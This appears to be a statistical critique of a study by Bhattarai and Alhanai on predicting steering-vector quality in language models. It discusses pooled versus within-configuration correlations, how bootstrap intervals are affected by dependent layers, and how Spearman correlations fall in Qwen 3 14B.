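Pooling results from many recipes or datasets can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. In artificial data, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a pooled correlation of 0.91 between their signal-to-noise ratio and the accuracy of the extracted vector. To check whether pooling had produced this correlation, they also computed it within each of 300 configurations, using 20 results each. The median was 0.92, and the middle half of the values were between 0.89 and 0.96.

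The check gave a different result for intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the differences within pairs vary along. Its correlation with the vector's accuracy was −0.42 when configurations were pooled, but the median correlation within configurations was 0.006. The pooled correlation came from differences between configurations, so intrinsic dimension can't be used to identify the better vector within a configuration.

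Bhattarai and Alhanai report each correlation for the real models with a 95 per cent interval from 5,000 bootstrap samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the ratio and steering success was 0.69, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.74. Each observation is one dataset at one layer, and the layers of a dataset are not independent. If the bootstrap drew these observations one by one, the interval is too narrow. In the extreme case where extra layers added no information, the 38 datasets would give an interval of 0.47 to 0.83. Resampling whole datasets, with all their layers, would avoid the problem.

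In Qwen 3 14B, removing average differences between datasets lowered the Pearson correlation only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, but lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.68 to 0.43. The ratio is therefore less reliable for ranking layers within a single dataset than the pooled Spearman correlation suggests.

The intervals don't include variation between runs, because the bootstrap resamples finished results and each dataset is split into training and test halves only once. Bhattarai and Alhanai could use saved activations to compute new vectors and ratios for other splits, but they would have to run the steering tests again.
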